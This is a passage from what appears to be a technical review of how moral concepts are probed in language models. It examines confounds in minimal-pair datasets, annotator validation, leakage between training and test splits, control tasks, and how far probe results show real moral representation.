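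A probe can do well on pairs like that without detecting anything moral, because moral sentences are nearly always about people, and sentences about weather or cooking often aren't. Reblitz-Richardson later removed cues from animacy (whether a sentence is about living beings) and register (its style and formality). *Output Dilution* reports that accuracy then fell in the early layers of two models, OLMo-2 and OLMoE. It fell further in OLMoE, a model from Ai2 that sends each token through a few of its 64 specialized subnetworks. At least some of the earlier accuracy had therefore come from the cues, so comparing the two models on the old pairs would have partly measured how much each one's accuracy depended on the cues.

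### Edits by language models, and rewriting twice

Matched neutral sentences are better than a pool, but language models tend to change more than instructed when they write them. A model told to remove the moral content from a sentence may also shorten it, smooth its grammar or move it to a new setting. A change the model makes every time remains after averaging, just as *b* does.

The problem is worst when a person writes the moral sentences and a model writes the neutral ones, because a probe could then score well by telling human writing from machine writing. If a model writes both, the two versions may still differ in style, since the model writes the moral sentence freely and then has to fit the neutral one to it.

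Reward models score a language model's answers during training. In *RATE* (2024), Reber and colleagues measured how much these scores depend on a quality such as sentiment by using a language model to rewrite answers with that quality changed. Because the rewriting also changes other things, they rewrote twice and compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original.

For a moral pair, it would work as follows. Let *r* be the trace that rewriting leaves on a sentence's activation, whatever the instruction was. A researcher starts from a human-written moral sentence and asks a model for a neutral version. Subtracting the rewrite from the original gives

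*m* + *b* − *r*

plus the trace of the particular words. The researcher then asks the model to put the moral content back into the neutral version. Both rewrites now carry *r*, so subtracting the neutral one from the new moral one gives

(*m* + *b* + *r*) − *r* = *m* + *b*

This assumes that the second rewriting leaves no further trace. That is plausible for changes like smoothing the grammar, because a smooth sentence has little left to fix, but less so for shortening, which a model could do again each time.

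Rewriting twice doesn't change *b*. If the second rewrite always restores moral content with unpleasant words, the new pair is as confounded with valence as the old one. The second rewrite may still help, because it starts from the neutral sentence and can stay closer to it than the original did. Given "She reported her company's quarterly earnings to the board", a model might restore moral content by replacing "reported" with "falsified". That would be a true minimal pair, unlike the printed one about illegal dumping. It would also be about honesty instead of loyalty, so someone would have to recheck its label.

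### Pairs whose verdict depends on the rest of the sentence

In a pair like "betrayed" / "greeted", the contrast word settles the matter by itself. Reblitz-Richardson wrote 200 further pairs by hand to make this harder. In these better-worse pairs, with one version labeled moral and the other immoral, the main verb stays the same and one or two milder words change. Reblitz-Richardson calls them compositional, because a reader has to combine those words with the rest of the sentence. There are 50 of each of four constructions:

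| Construction | Version labeled moral | Replacement in the version labeled immoral |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | "She lied to her parents to protect her younger brother today" | "humiliate" for "protect" |
| Target | "He gave the last loaf of bread to the hungry stranger at the door" | "wealthy" for "hungry" |
| Consequence | "He kept the secret about the surprise to keep his sister safe today" | "hurt" for "safe" |
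| Role | "The judge accepted the gift to free the innocent prisoner from prison" | "guilty" for "innocent" |

A program checks every pair against five rules. The two versions may differ in length by at most two words, and each must be 8 to 20 words long. They must share at least 60 per cent of their content words, which are the words left after removing function words. Neither may contain any of 47 strongly charged words, such as "murder", "torture" and "stole". No sentence may appear twice.

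The overlap gate conflicts with the purpose of the set. When the moral difference has to come from a combination of words, a writer would naturally change several of them, but that reduces the overlap. The sentence about lying to one's parents has six content words: "lied", "parents", "protect", "younger", "brother" and "today". Changing one leaves an overlap of 0.83. Changing two leaves 0.67, which still passes, but changing three leaves 0.50, which fails. Reblitz-Richardson needed about five rounds of rewriting before all 200 pairs passed, and describes the result as the balance that was achievable.

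Most of the pairs are therefore close to ordinary one-word swaps, in which the contrast word is a cue however mild the word is. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges this and relies on later probe tests, rather than the gates, to show that a model uses the context.

The five gates set strict requirements for the form of a pair, but none of them tests whether a label is right. The three pairs printed in *Output Dilution* would fail the overlap gate. So would "She betrayed the woman" / "She greeted the woman", which is too short and shares only one of its two content words.

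### Doubtful labels and words that are not mild

In two of the pairs, the version meant to be immoral doesn't seem immoral. Most people would call giving the last loaf of bread to a wealthy stranger a waste, or at most say that someone else needed it more. Another pair changes the recipient of a warm coat from a "shivering child" waiting in the rain to a "bored heir", and giving a coat to a bored heir isn't wrong either. In the pair about the judge, the problem is in the version meant to be moral. A judge who accepts a gift in exchange for freeing a prisoner has apparently taken a bribe, which is hard to call moral even when the prisoner is innocent.

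How much this matters depends on how the researcher uses the pairs. The two pairs about giving work as better-worse comparisons because nearly everybody would agree that the bread should go to the hungry stranger. A difference of means averages over such comparisons, so it requires only that the order within each pair be right. A probe, however, classifies single sentences. It has to put the gift to the wealthy stranger in the same class as lying to humiliate one's brother, and a model that correctly represented the gift as harmless would be marked wrong.

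The contrast words aren't always as mild as claimed, either. Reblitz-Richardson counts "humiliate" among words that are neutral or only weakly charged on their own. It passes the gate because it isn't one of the 47 listed words, but humiliating someone almost always wrongs them, and a reader who saw only "protect" and "humiliate" could guess which version was which. The same is true of "deprive", which replaces "provide for" in a pair about a mother's savings.

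The target pairs are better in this respect because the valence of their contrast words doesn't favor the right answer. "Hungry" and "shivering" are less pleasant than "wealthy" and "bored", or at least no more pleasant, yet they belong to the versions labeled moral. If a set contained enough such pairs, the valence of the words would partly cancel when the researcher averaged over all four constructions, and *b* would be smaller than in a set where every worse version has the less pleasant word.

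Some of the immoral versions are also strange, which is a confound that the gates don't check for. One man invites a new colleague to lunch "to make her feel unwelcome". Another keeps a secret about a surprise "to keep his sister hurt today". The moral versions, which use "welcome" and "safe" instead, are much more ordinary. Language models are trained to predict text, so their activations are likely to reflect how unexpected a word is. If odd wording is more common in the immoral versions throughout the set, a probe could use it to identify them without detecting anything about morality. Asking people to rate how natural each sentence sounds would show whether the immoral versions are odder overall.

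### Pairs that five people rated

Liga and colleagues also used rules to check the form of their pairs, but left the labels to people. Their pairs are short phrases that differ in one to three tokens, such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground" / "Mocking a crying child at the playground". The moral pairs involve harm, fairness, honesty, consent, property or loyalty. The normative pairs also contrast better with worse, but are judged by prudence, etiquette, aesthetics or the quality of evidence. In the descriptive pairs, one thing or situation is better than the other, but nobody's conduct is being judged.

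The moral and normative pairs use the same four sentence patterns in similar proportions. Depending on the pattern, the two sentences in a pair differ in the first verb, a function word, an object or its description, or the purpose or reason at the end. This keeps the position and size of the edit from revealing which standard applies.

The strictest formal requirement is that the two versions have the same number of tokens, because activation patching copies outputs position by position. Suppose a model treats "Comforting" as one token but splits "Mocking" into two. Every later word in the second phrase would then be one position further along, and a patch from the first phrase into the second would put the output for "crying" where the output for "a" belongs. The answer might then change only because the patch had misaligned the words.

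Equal length also removes a difference that a probe could use, even when the method doesn't compare positions. Reblitz-Richardson, for example, averages activations over all tokens, so the contrast word makes up a fifth of a five-token average but only a sixth of a six-token one.

Giving both members of a pair the same number of tokens is harder across several models, because different models split words differently. Liga and colleagues used 14 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with three tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens), and required equal length in all three. Matching the number of words doesn't guarantee this. The requirement probably also favors common words, since tokenizers tend to split rare ones into pieces.

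Of 282 candidates that met the formal requirements, five annotators rated 242: 89 written as moral, 113 as normative and 40 as descriptive. All five were fluent in English. They didn't know which category a pair belonged to, that there were categories at all, or what the study expected. For each pair, they answered four questions:

- Which version is better?
- How much worse is the other one?
- Is anyone's action, choice or work being judged?
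- If so, how much is the difference a matter of morality, prudence, etiquette, aesthetics and evidence, each on a scale from 0 to 3?

The separate scales let an annotator rate a difference as both moral and a matter of etiquette, an overlap that a forced choice would have hidden.

Liga and colleagues set the rule for keeping a pair before they collected any ratings. At least four of the five annotators had to choose the intended better version, and at least four had to identify the intended class of standard (moral, non-moral or none). The median moral rating had to be at least 2 for a moral pair and at most 1 for any other pair.

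### One pair through the checks

The crying-child pair passed all of these checks, but small changes could have made it fail some of them. The ratings in this example are invented unless otherwise stated.

The phrase must have the same number of tokens with "Comforting" as with "Mocking" in every model. If a writer used "Ridiculing" instead of "Mocking" and one tokenizer split it into more tokens than "Comforting", the pair would be rejected, even if it was otherwise good.

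Next, the phrase must not contain any word that counts as a verdict, such as "right", "good" or "wrong". "Saying the right thing to a crying child" would put "right" into the prompt, and the model might simply repeat it.

The pair also can't share half of its content words with any other pair, so the set can't include a second pair about a crying child at a playground. This rule stops a set from growing by reusing the same few words in new sentences, which would repeat the traces of those words.

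Annotators then judge the pair, and all of them are likely to prefer comforting to mocking and to call the difference moral. If the worse version had been "Ignoring a crying child at the playground", three annotators might see a failure of care, while two might think it merely impolite for a stranger. With moral ratings of 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1, the median of 2 would be high enough, but the pair would still fail because only three of the five saw the difference as mainly moral.

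A pair that people accept can still be unusable for a particular model if that model shows almost no preference between the two versions. Between 57 and all 80 of the final moral pairs were usable, depending on the model and the fixed wording around the phrase.

### What the ratings establish

227 pairs remained after the annotators' ratings: 80 moral, 107 normative and all 40 descriptive. Of the normative pairs, 37 are about prudence, 22 about etiquette, 24 about aesthetics and 24 about evidence. In the 15 rejected pairs, nine moral and six normative, a second standard seemed as relevant as the intended one.

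Annotators agreed almost perfectly on which version was better (α = 0.977, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). They agreed less on which standard applied (α = 0.738), though agreement rose to 0.851 when the four non-moral standards were counted as one class, as the rule treats them. Labels that separate moral from non-moral pairs are therefore more reliable than labels that separate, say, etiquette from prudence. People find it easier to say which act is worse than to say why, but a study of moral representation needs to know why.

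Among the remaining pairs, the moral ones had an average moral rating of 2.8 out of 3 and averaged no more than 0.2 on any other standard. The normative ones had an average moral rating of 0.2, and 61 of the 107 got a moral rating of 0 from every annotator. No comparable evidence supports the labels of Reblitz-Richardson's compositional pairs. The bread pair might well pass a test like this, since annotators judge only which version is better and by what standard, not whether the worse one is immoral.

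Liga and colleagues also guarded against picking pairs to suit the result. They ran all the models on every candidate pair, but settled the final list from the ratings alone before looking at any model's output. A researcher who has already seen the results can find reasons to reject an inconvenient pair as badly written.

But the ratings don't show that the standard is the *only* thing that changes. The raters weren't asked how pleasant, common or natural the phrases were. "Mocking" is a less pleasant word than "Comforting", even if five people agree that mocking is also morally worse. The swap can also change the event. One of the prudence pairs sets "Inspecting the tent before the first camping trip" against "Forgetting the tent before the first camping trip", and the second phrase could mean that the tent stayed at home. In another pair, "Trusting" a surprising statistic before citing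 it is worse than "Verifying" it, although "Trusting" is the more pleasant word. Pairs like this help separate valence from judgment, but the rule for keeping pairs didn't require them.

The rule also selects for easy cases, because a pair stays only if at least four of five people agree on both the verdict and the standard. Almost everyone agrees that comforting a child is better than mocking one. Whether an employee should report her company's crimes involves loyalty, honesty and harm, and annotators might disagree about which matters most. That would be a good reason to leave the pair out of a minimal-pair study, where a wrong label does more harm than a missing pair. But a component found with these 80 pairs has then been tested on moral judgments that hardly anyone disputes, and it may behave differently where people's moral standards conflict.

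## Probing experiments: the word or the meaning of the sentence

A probe can tell "She betrayed the woman" from "She greeted the woman" by the verb alone. The hand-written compositional pairs make this shortcut harder to use. Reblitz-Richardson probed one small model at many points early in its training, using both sets of moral pairs and two sets of non-moral pairs.

### Four probes on 37 checkpoints

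Ai2 has published checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, which are copies of the model saved at regular intervals during training. Reblitz-Richardson used 37 of them, from step 0, when the weights are still random, to step 36,000, after about 76 billion tokens. Besides the 240 moral-neutral pairs and the 200 compositional ones, the study used 210 sentiment pairs, which swap a positive adjective for a negative one ("excellent food" / "terrible food"), and 210 syntax pairs, which break a rule of grammar ("She handed the finished report" / "She handed finished the report").

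The probing procedure was the same for all four sets. In the table, the onset is the first checkpoint at which accuracy, averaged over the 16 layers, reaches 0.70, and the plateau is that average at step 36,000. The lexical floor is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only word counts.

| Pairs | Onset step | Accuracy at onset | Plateau | Lexical floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral-neutral, single moral word | 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
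| Sentiment | 2,000 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Compositional moral | 5,000 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Syntax | 6,000 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.59 |

The moral-neutral probe succeeds earliest in training and the syntax probe latest. The probes' lexical floors, the accuracies achievable from the words alone, follow the same order from highest to lowest. If the words alone are enough to classify most sentences, a probe needs little more than activations that differ from word to word, which exist very early in training. Otherwise, the model has to combine words before the probe can succeed. The order of onset is therefore not enough to show that the model can tell moral from neutral before it can tell grammatical from ungrammatical.

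At step 1,000, the moral-neutral probes averaged 0.76, 10 points below a baseline that uses only word counts. At onset, the sentiment probes were 1 point below their word-count baseline, while the compositional and syntax probes were 8 and 13 points above theirs. A fixed threshold of 0.70 therefore means something different for each set.

Two rankings of four items agree by chance once in 24 times, so the match between onset and floor is weak evidence on its own. The mechanism is the better argument, and Reblitz-Richardson accepts it, agreeing that moral vocabulary becomes separable from neutral vocabulary at step 1,000 but that this doesn't show when a moral concept emerges. The date for the compositional pairs is also uncertain, because four random divisions into training and test pairs put it at 4,000, 4,000, 7,000 and 7,000 steps. The later two come after the only estimate for syntax.

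Accuracy on the moral-neutral and sentiment pairs jumps within about 1,000 steps and stays flat, while accuracy on the other two sets climbs over 3,000 to 5,000 steps and levels off at 0.77. That ceiling may be as much as a model of this size encodes, or it may be a limit of the method, because averaging the activations over all tokens discards much of the information about which word was where. Running the compositional pairs on larger models would help to decide between these explanations, but Reblitz-Richardson has not yet done so.

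A probe's accuracy is a poor guide to what a model can do. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, trained probes to recover the grammatical structure of sentences from the activations of 32 models. They then compared the probes' scores with how often each model gave the higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a BLiMP pair. Across the full set of pairs, the probes' scores did not predict the models' results.

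Because accuracy on the moral-neutral pairs barely changes after step 4,000, Reblitz-Richardson introduced a second measure, fragility, based on the smallest level of random noise in the test activations that pushes a probe's accuracy below 0.6. That level fell from an average of 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000, and late layers tolerated far more noise than early ones. Most of this is an effect of scale, since the numbers in late activations are about eight times as large as in early ones and the same noise disturbs them less. When Reblitz-Richardson rescaled every layer to the same size, the decline disappeared (13.8 to 15.0), and the advantage of late layers shrank from as much as 14.7-fold to about twofold. In the follow-up on moral foundations, Reblitz-Richardson found no foundation reliably more robust than the others once accuracy was averaged over several random draws of noise.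 However, a copy of the model fine-tuned on repeated statements like "Stealing is wrong" tolerated less noise than copies fine-tuned on fables or on Darwin, despite having the same probe accuracy. This difference survived rescaling, though the confidence interval for the comparison with the fables copy only just excluded zero.

### Dividing the pairs into training and test sets

For the lexical floor, Reblitz-Richardson fitted a logistic regression to word counts, weighted so that words found in many sentences count for less. This classifier ignores word order. The two syntax examples above contain the same words, so it labels them the same way and gets exactly one right. On the compositional pairs, it scores 0.64 for motive, 0.61 for consequence, 0.59 for target and 0.57 for role.

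Such scores are meaningful only if both sentences in a pair are in the training set or both are in the test set. Suppose "She lied to her parents to protect her younger brother today" is in the training set, labeled moral, and the version with "humiliate" instead of "protect" is in the test set. The test sentence shares five of its six content words with a sentence labeled moral, so a classifier is likely to mislabel it as moral. If this happens throughout the set, accuracy drops below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

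*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) measured the effect of splitting pairs between training and test data, using pairs in which one text conflicts with what a model has memorized. A probe on layer 8 scored 0.244 when a random split separated the two halves of pairs and 0.56 when the halves stayed together. Leakage can also inflate a score if related examples tend to share a label. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a study of probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct, found this error in earlier work on the same model, which had randomly split rows from the same question between training and test data.

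Reblitz-Richardson scores the word-count classifier by whichever is larger, its accuracy or 1 minus its accuracy. An accuracy of 0.25 therefore counts as 0.75, because reversing every answer would make the classifier right three times in four. Otherwise, a classifier that found a real regularity but applied it backwards would make the words look uninformative. The scoring also raises the level expected from pure guessing. Each construction contains 100 sentences, for which independent guesses would average about 0.54 instead of 0.50, so the floor of 0.57 for the role pairs indicates close to no information. This bias is conservative, because a higher floor makes the test harder for the language model.

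The floor is also an uncertain estimate. Florian Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, used probes to look for signs that a model had seen test questions during training, and subtracted a baseline to allow for superficial differences between the texts. When he re-estimated that baseline with other random divisions, it changed by more than the chance variation he was testing against. Once he included this uncertainty, his one significant result went from *p* = 0.0075 to *p* = 0.0745. For the moral pairs, an accuracy near 0.6 on 100 sentences has a standard error of roughly 0.05. The compositional probes' 8-point lead at onset is therefore weak evidence, whereas a lead of 20 points or more would be hard to attribute to chance.

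### Control tasks and held-out words

Keeping both sentences of a pair in the same split doesn't stop a probe from memorizing words. If "betrayed" occurs in ten pairs, nine of them can be in the training set, and the probe can then classify the tenth just by recognizing the verb.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorize. They trained probes on an older language model, ELMo, to label each word's part of speech. They also trained probes on a control task in which each distinct word has a fixed, randomly assigned label, so "dog" might always be an adverb. A probe can learn these labels only by memorizing the one assigned to each word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

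A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of only 4.5. The network's high control score shows that it could have reached most of its score on the real task by memorizing. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second but less selective, perhaps because a probe can identify a word more easily from the first layer.

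A control task has to contain the shortcut that the researcher suspects. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes activations at successive positions in a chain of reasoning. A probe might succeed just by detecting the position, so the control gives all activations at one position the same random label. The equivalent for moral pairs would give each contrast word a fixed random label. Accuracy on this control would show how much of the 0.96 a probe could get from verbs it had already seen.

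A more direct check is to train the probe without any of the "betray" pairs and then test it on those pairs (a leave-one-word-out split). The split should keep all inflected forms of a word together, or "betraying" may end up in the training set and "betrayed" in the test set. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) divides its data by dictionary form for this reason.

Reblitz-Richardson describes three checks for the moral-neutral pairs but did not run them: leave-one-word-out splits, paraphrases of the test sentences, and new pairs in which a superficial cue, such as sentence length, no longer correlates with the label. Reblitz-Richardson skipped the held-out words and the new pairs on the grounds that the compositional results answer a stronger version of the same question. That is a fair argument about what the model encodes, but it leaves untested how much of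 the 0.96 on the moral-neutral pairs comes from familiar words.

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that probes trained to separate harmful requests from harmless ones relied heavily on the way harmful requests tend to open. The probes were more than 98 per cent accurate on data like their training data, but simple classifiers using single words and short phrases scored between 84 and 100 per cent. Wang and colleagues then used a language model to make the harmful requests harmless while keeping their form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8 to 37 per cent of these harmless versions correctly. When a paraphrase changed the form as well, accuracy recovered to between 83 and 100 per cent. The harmful and harmless texts in the study came from separate collections with different phrasing, a flaw that minimal pairs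 are designed to avoid. But the probes also reacted to single words, wrongly flagging 40 to 80 per cent of harmless questions like "How to kill a Python process". Minimal pairs do not prevent this kind of error.

High selectivity is weaker evidence for moral pairs than the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests. The survey takes it as a sign that a representation genuinely encodes the property under study. Control tasks and held-out words both detect memorization, but a probe that was never trained on "betrayed" may still classify it correctly because the model represents it much like "cheated" and "robbed". The probe would then be generalizing from word to word without using the rest of the sentence.

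### Transfer to a new kind of sentence

Reblitz-Richardson's main positive result comes from the final version of OLMo-2 1B, after about 2.2 trillion tokens of training. Reblitz-Richardson held out each of the four compositional constructions in turn, trained a probe on the other three, and tested it on the held-out one, which shares almost no contrast words with them.

The probe's accuracy on the construction left out of its training averaged 0.85, ranging from 0.80 to 0.91. This is close to the 0.86 it reached at layer 7 when trained and tested on all four constructions. The plateau of 0.77 was lower because it averages all the layers and comes from a much earlier checkpoint. The word-count classifier averaged 0.60 on the same transfer. Within single constructions, probes scored 20 to 28 points higher than the word-count classifier. The gap was largest on the role pairs, where the classifier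 scored 0.57 and the probe 0.85.

Over the early checkpoints, transfer starts at 0.55 with random weights, passes 0.70 by step 3,000 and levels off at about 0.82 by step 9,000. Accuracy within constructions is highest in layers 8 to 10, in the middle of the network.

This experiment is much better than the one with "betrayed" and "greeted", because memorizing "protect" and "humiliate" would not help a probe classify sentences about hungry and wealthy strangers. Something in the activations separates the moral from the immoral versions across four rather different constructions, and Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model "reads moral valence from context".

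### Whether word vectors would do as well

The evidence for that last step is the gap between 0.85 and 0.60. The following analysis of how much the gap can show goes beyond what Reblitz-Richardson tested.

If neither "protect" nor "humiliate" occurs in the training data, the word-count classifier gives both versions of the pair about the lie the same score, because all their other words are the same. It therefore gets exactly one right, so its accuracy on such pairs is 0.50 whatever the words mean. We would expect an average of 0.60 if about one pair in five contained a contrast word from the training data that pointed to the right answer, and accuracy on the rest was 0.50. The average mostly confirms that the constructions share few contrast words. It provides almost no evidence about how informative those words are, because the classifier can't use words absent from its training data.

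Static embeddings such as GloVe, which give each word one fixed vector, place words with similar associations near each other. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) fitted an axis in GloVe space to people's ratings of how pleasant 13,915 English words are, and positions along the axis correlated with the ratings at 0.73. The words at the unpleasant end included one group about crime and threat and another of moral condemnation, such as "heinous" and "vile". *Representing Affect Information in Word Embeddings* (2022) also found that GloVe captures pleasantness well, sometimes better than the contextual model BERT. *Learning Neural Word Salience Scores* (2017) reports that earlier researchers had used word embeddings to extrapolate such ratings to new words.

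In all six pairs that Reblitz-Richardson prints for motive, consequence and role, the moral version has the more pleasant contrast word. A probe could therefore learn from "protect" and "humiliate" that pleasant words go with the moral label, and apply this to "innocent" and "guilty" without combining either word with the rest of the sentence.

The target pairs are evidence against this explanation. A probe that had learned only that pleasant means moral would get "hungry" and "wealthy" backwards, yet no construction scored below 0.80 in the transfer test. But only two of the 50 target pairs are in print, and the others may favor pleasant words. This inference also requires the transfer scores to be ordinary accuracies. If Reblitz-Richardson ignored sign when scoring them, as with word counts, a probe that got 85 per cent of the target pairs backwards would also score 0.85.

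Associations other than pleasantness could also carry over. "Hungry", "shivering", "protect", "safe" and "provide for" fit stories about looking after people in need, while "wealthy", "bored heir", "humiliate" and "deprive" don't. If static vectors reflect that theme, a probe could rely on it across constructions, including in the target pairs.

The important comparison is with static embeddings. A researcher could average the word vectors in each sentence, as He and colleagues did for the BLiMP pairs, then train a classifier on three constructions and test it on the fourth. The vectors that OLMo-2 assigns to tokens before its first layer would work and would take very little compute to use. A score of about 0.60 would make Reblitz-Richardson's conclusion much more secure, while a score of about 0.80 would mean that word associations could explain nearly all of the transfer. We can't tell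 which outcome to expect from the course of training, because word vectors start out random and acquire their associations during the same early steps. The peak in the middle layers suggests that the model adds something to the words, but those layers may also be refining the meanings of individual words.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, offer a more sensitive version of this comparison. Subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's score can mislead when each captures a different part of the answer. They instead train one probe on the static vector *B* alone and another on *B* together with the activation *h*:

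gain = performance(*B* and *h*) − performance(*B* alone)

The activation is then credited only with information that the static vector lacks. In one of their tests, the two contextual layers of ELMo added 0.17 and 0.13 bits of information about whether a sentence was positive or negative, out of a maximum of 1 bit. Contextual layers can therefore add information about something like valence beyond what the words supply, and they may well do so for the moral pairs too.

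Better pairs, built like the earlier sentences about kind and cruel people, could settle the matter without a baseline. If one contrast word marks the better act in some sentences and the worse act in others, no classifier that simply adds up word vectors can succeed:

- "She fed the hungry man" should score higher than "She fed the wealthy man", which requires "hungry" to contribute more than "wealthy".
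- "She robbed the wealthy man" should score higher than "She robbed the hungry man", which requires the opposite.

A linear probe on averaged static vectors can put only one of these pairs in the right order. A probe on contextual activations can order both correctly if the model combines the verb with its object. The probe could again rely on consistency of tone, since the better version in both pairs mixes a pleasant word with an unpleasant one. The set would also need cases whose better version is consistent in tone, such as "convicted the guilty man" and "released the innocent man".

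### One changed digit

All these probes classify one sentence at a time. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Shalev Merin, 2026) shows how much difference using the pairs themselves makes in arithmetic, where the truth is easier to establish than in ethics.

Shalev Merin took 77 school-level word problems and chose one or two numbers in each. Each chosen number had ten copies of its problem, differing only in that number's last digit, for a total of 137 sets of ten. A language model processed each copy, and a probe then predicted the digit from the activation at the last token of the prompt, well after the number itself. Guessing would be right one time in ten.

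An ordinary probe, given one activation at a time and tested on unfamiliar problems, scored 0.12 to 0.27 in three of the four models. The pair-based probe is the same kind of classifier, but Shalev Merin first subtracts the average activation of the ten copies from each copy's activation, which removes whatever the copies have in common. It averaged 0.79 to 0.88 in the same three models and reached 0.92 to 0.97 in the fourth, Ouro-1.4B. Even when the training data was increased to 45,000 questions, the best result from single prompts was 0.52.

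The digit is hard to find in a single prompt because its effect is small. In Ouro-1.4B, the ten copies of a problem varied only 5 to 7 per cent as much as different problems did. Subtraction removes the larger variation between problems. Subtracting one other version gave 0.65 to 0.90 across the four models, so ordinary pairs have most of the advantage of using ten copies.

A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a feature for a moral concept. The compositional probes that level off at 0.77 classify single sentences that differ in topic, length and wording. A moral difference may be small compared with these differences, as the digit was. Subtracting each pair's average activation from the activations of both its sentences might reveal more.

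But subtraction reveals the contrast word just as readily. Shalev Merin added an irrelevant sentence to each problem, about a nearby park with 43 red benches, and varied either the number or the color. In Ouro-1.4B, the pair-based probe identified the color word from the last token of the prompt with 0.99 to 1.00 accuracy, and the number with 0.96 to 1.00. Changing that number almost never altered the first token of the model's answer. The encoding was also much the same from problem to problem, since a probe trained on relevant numbers could identify the irrelevant ones with 0.78 to 0.97 accuracy. When the probe got a digit wrong, its prediction was no closer to the true value than a random guess. The encoding apparently records the token rather than the size of the number.

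If the color of a park bench is still detectable at the end of an arithmetic problem, "betrayed" is very likely detectable at the end of "She betrayed the woman". A probe on the difference between the two versions can always use the word itself.

For arithmetic, Shalev Merin's remedy is to vary two inputs together and compare the probe on the activation with one that receives only the identities of the inputs. If the activation contained only separate copies of the two inputs, neither probe could do better than the other. A higher score for the probe on the activation therefore shows that the model has combined its inputs. It doesn't show that the model computed the sum, because a fairly arbitrary mixture of two numbers also makes many functions of them detectable. Likewise, a probe that passed this test on the pairs with "fed", "robbed", "hungry" and "wealthy" would show that the model combines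 the act with its target, but not that the result is a moral judgment.

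## Comparisons with non-moral pairs: moral, or merely good against bad

A probe that combines an act with its target may still respond to something other than morality. One test is to run the same analysis on non-moral pairs of the same form and check whether the moral pairs give a larger result. In the earlier notation, the non-moral pairs should contain *b*, the unwanted difference that repeats in every pair, but not the moral feature *m*.

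In practice, a comparison set contains only part of *b*, which limits the conclusion. Pairs that differ in tense show what any contrast between two classes of sentences produces. Pairs about good and bad luck also differ in pleasantness, and pairs about good and bad manners differ in how well someone behaved. A moral result could be larger than the result for tense but no larger than the result for manners.

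### Six moral directions and six non-moral ones

Reblitz-Richardson compared moral-neutral pairs with pairs for unrelated concepts such as tense. One probe for each of the six moral foundations gave six directions in OLMo-2 1B. At layer 7, the 15 cosines between these directions were all positive and averaged 0.26. They would be close to 1 if the model had a single detector for moral content, and close to 0 if the foundations had nothing in common.

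The six non-moral directions, for sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, grammatical number and topic, had an average cosine of only 0.013 when every sentence had its own neutral partner. Each non-moral probe was trained on as many pairs as a moral one and was just as accurate. When Reblitz-Richardson resampled the training pairs, the gap between the moral and non-moral averages was 0.223, with a confidence interval of 0.202 to 0.244.

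If each direction, scaled to length 1, is the sum of a vector common to all six and a remainder unrelated to the other remainders, the mean cosine equals the squared length of the common vector. A mean cosine of 0.26 would then mean that the common vector makes up about a quarter of each direction by squared length. This common part develops during training. In the middle and late layers, the mean cosine is 0.06 when the weights are random, peaks at 0.34 around step 5,000 and declines to 0.29 by step 36,000.

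The comparison rules out that the method makes any six directions overlap, but it doesn't identify what the moral directions share. Moral sentences tend to be more emotional than their neutral partners. Of the six non-moral concepts, only sentiment has much to do with emotion, so the non-moral directions had no emotional component in common. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the shared part could be emotional salience and that the missing control is a set of matched pairs that are emotional but not moral. One could build six such sets, on topics such as illness, accidents, storms and reunions. If their directions also overlapped by about 0.26, emotion would be enough to explain the moral result. Balancing good deeds with bad ones doesn't control for emotion, because heroism and cruelty are both more emotional than neutral subjects.

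The comparison set also contains no non-moral norms. Directions for several kinds of rudeness or carelessness might share the part that the moral directions have in common, in which case "conduct that people judge" would describe that part better than "morality".

The directions are uncertain because each probe had only 64 training sentences. In layers 6 to 15, probes retrained on resampled pairs had cosines above 0.8 with the original, with one narrow exception. In earlier layers, most directions fell below 0.8. This check is lenient because a random resample of 32 pairs contains only about 20 different ones, all from the original 32, so it can't show how far the direction would move with new pairs.

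The choice of method also matters. At layer 0, the average cosine was 0.22 with probes and 0.41 with differences of means. The non-moral figure of 0.013 comes from probes, so it can't be used as a baseline for the 0.41. Principal component analysis of the pair differences worked poorly, with the first component accounting for only 8 to 11 per cent of the variation. That is close to the 12 per cent in the earlier worked example with 40 independent word pairs.

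Reblitz-Richardson also derived directions in OLMo-2 7B from 30 published vignettes, five per foundation, that other researchers had validated with human ratings. These directions overlapped even more, with an average cosine of 0.62 at layer 8. But they were all derived using the same neutral sentences, which inflates the average, as it did for the non-moral concepts.

The two datasets' directions for the *same* foundation had cosines of only 0.07 to 0.21 at layer 12. By the same method, directions for *different* foundations within the original dataset had an average cosine of 0.41 at layer 8. The dataset a direction came from apparently mattered more than the foundation it was meant to represent. But a direction computed from five vignettes is very noisy, and that noise may explain the whole difference.

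The original foundation directions did better on dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 300 dilemmas in which two foundations conflict, such as one about a nurse who breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. On average, the directions scored a dilemma above its neutral partner more than 90 per cent of the time. Reblitz-Richardson then trained new probes on the dilemmas. The directions of the two conflicting foundations accounted for about 12 per cent of the new probe's direction, compared with 4 per cent for pairs of foundations that the dilemma didn't involve. Something specific to each foundation therefore carries over to new sentences, but it is a small part of how the model represents a dilemma.

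### Morality against convention

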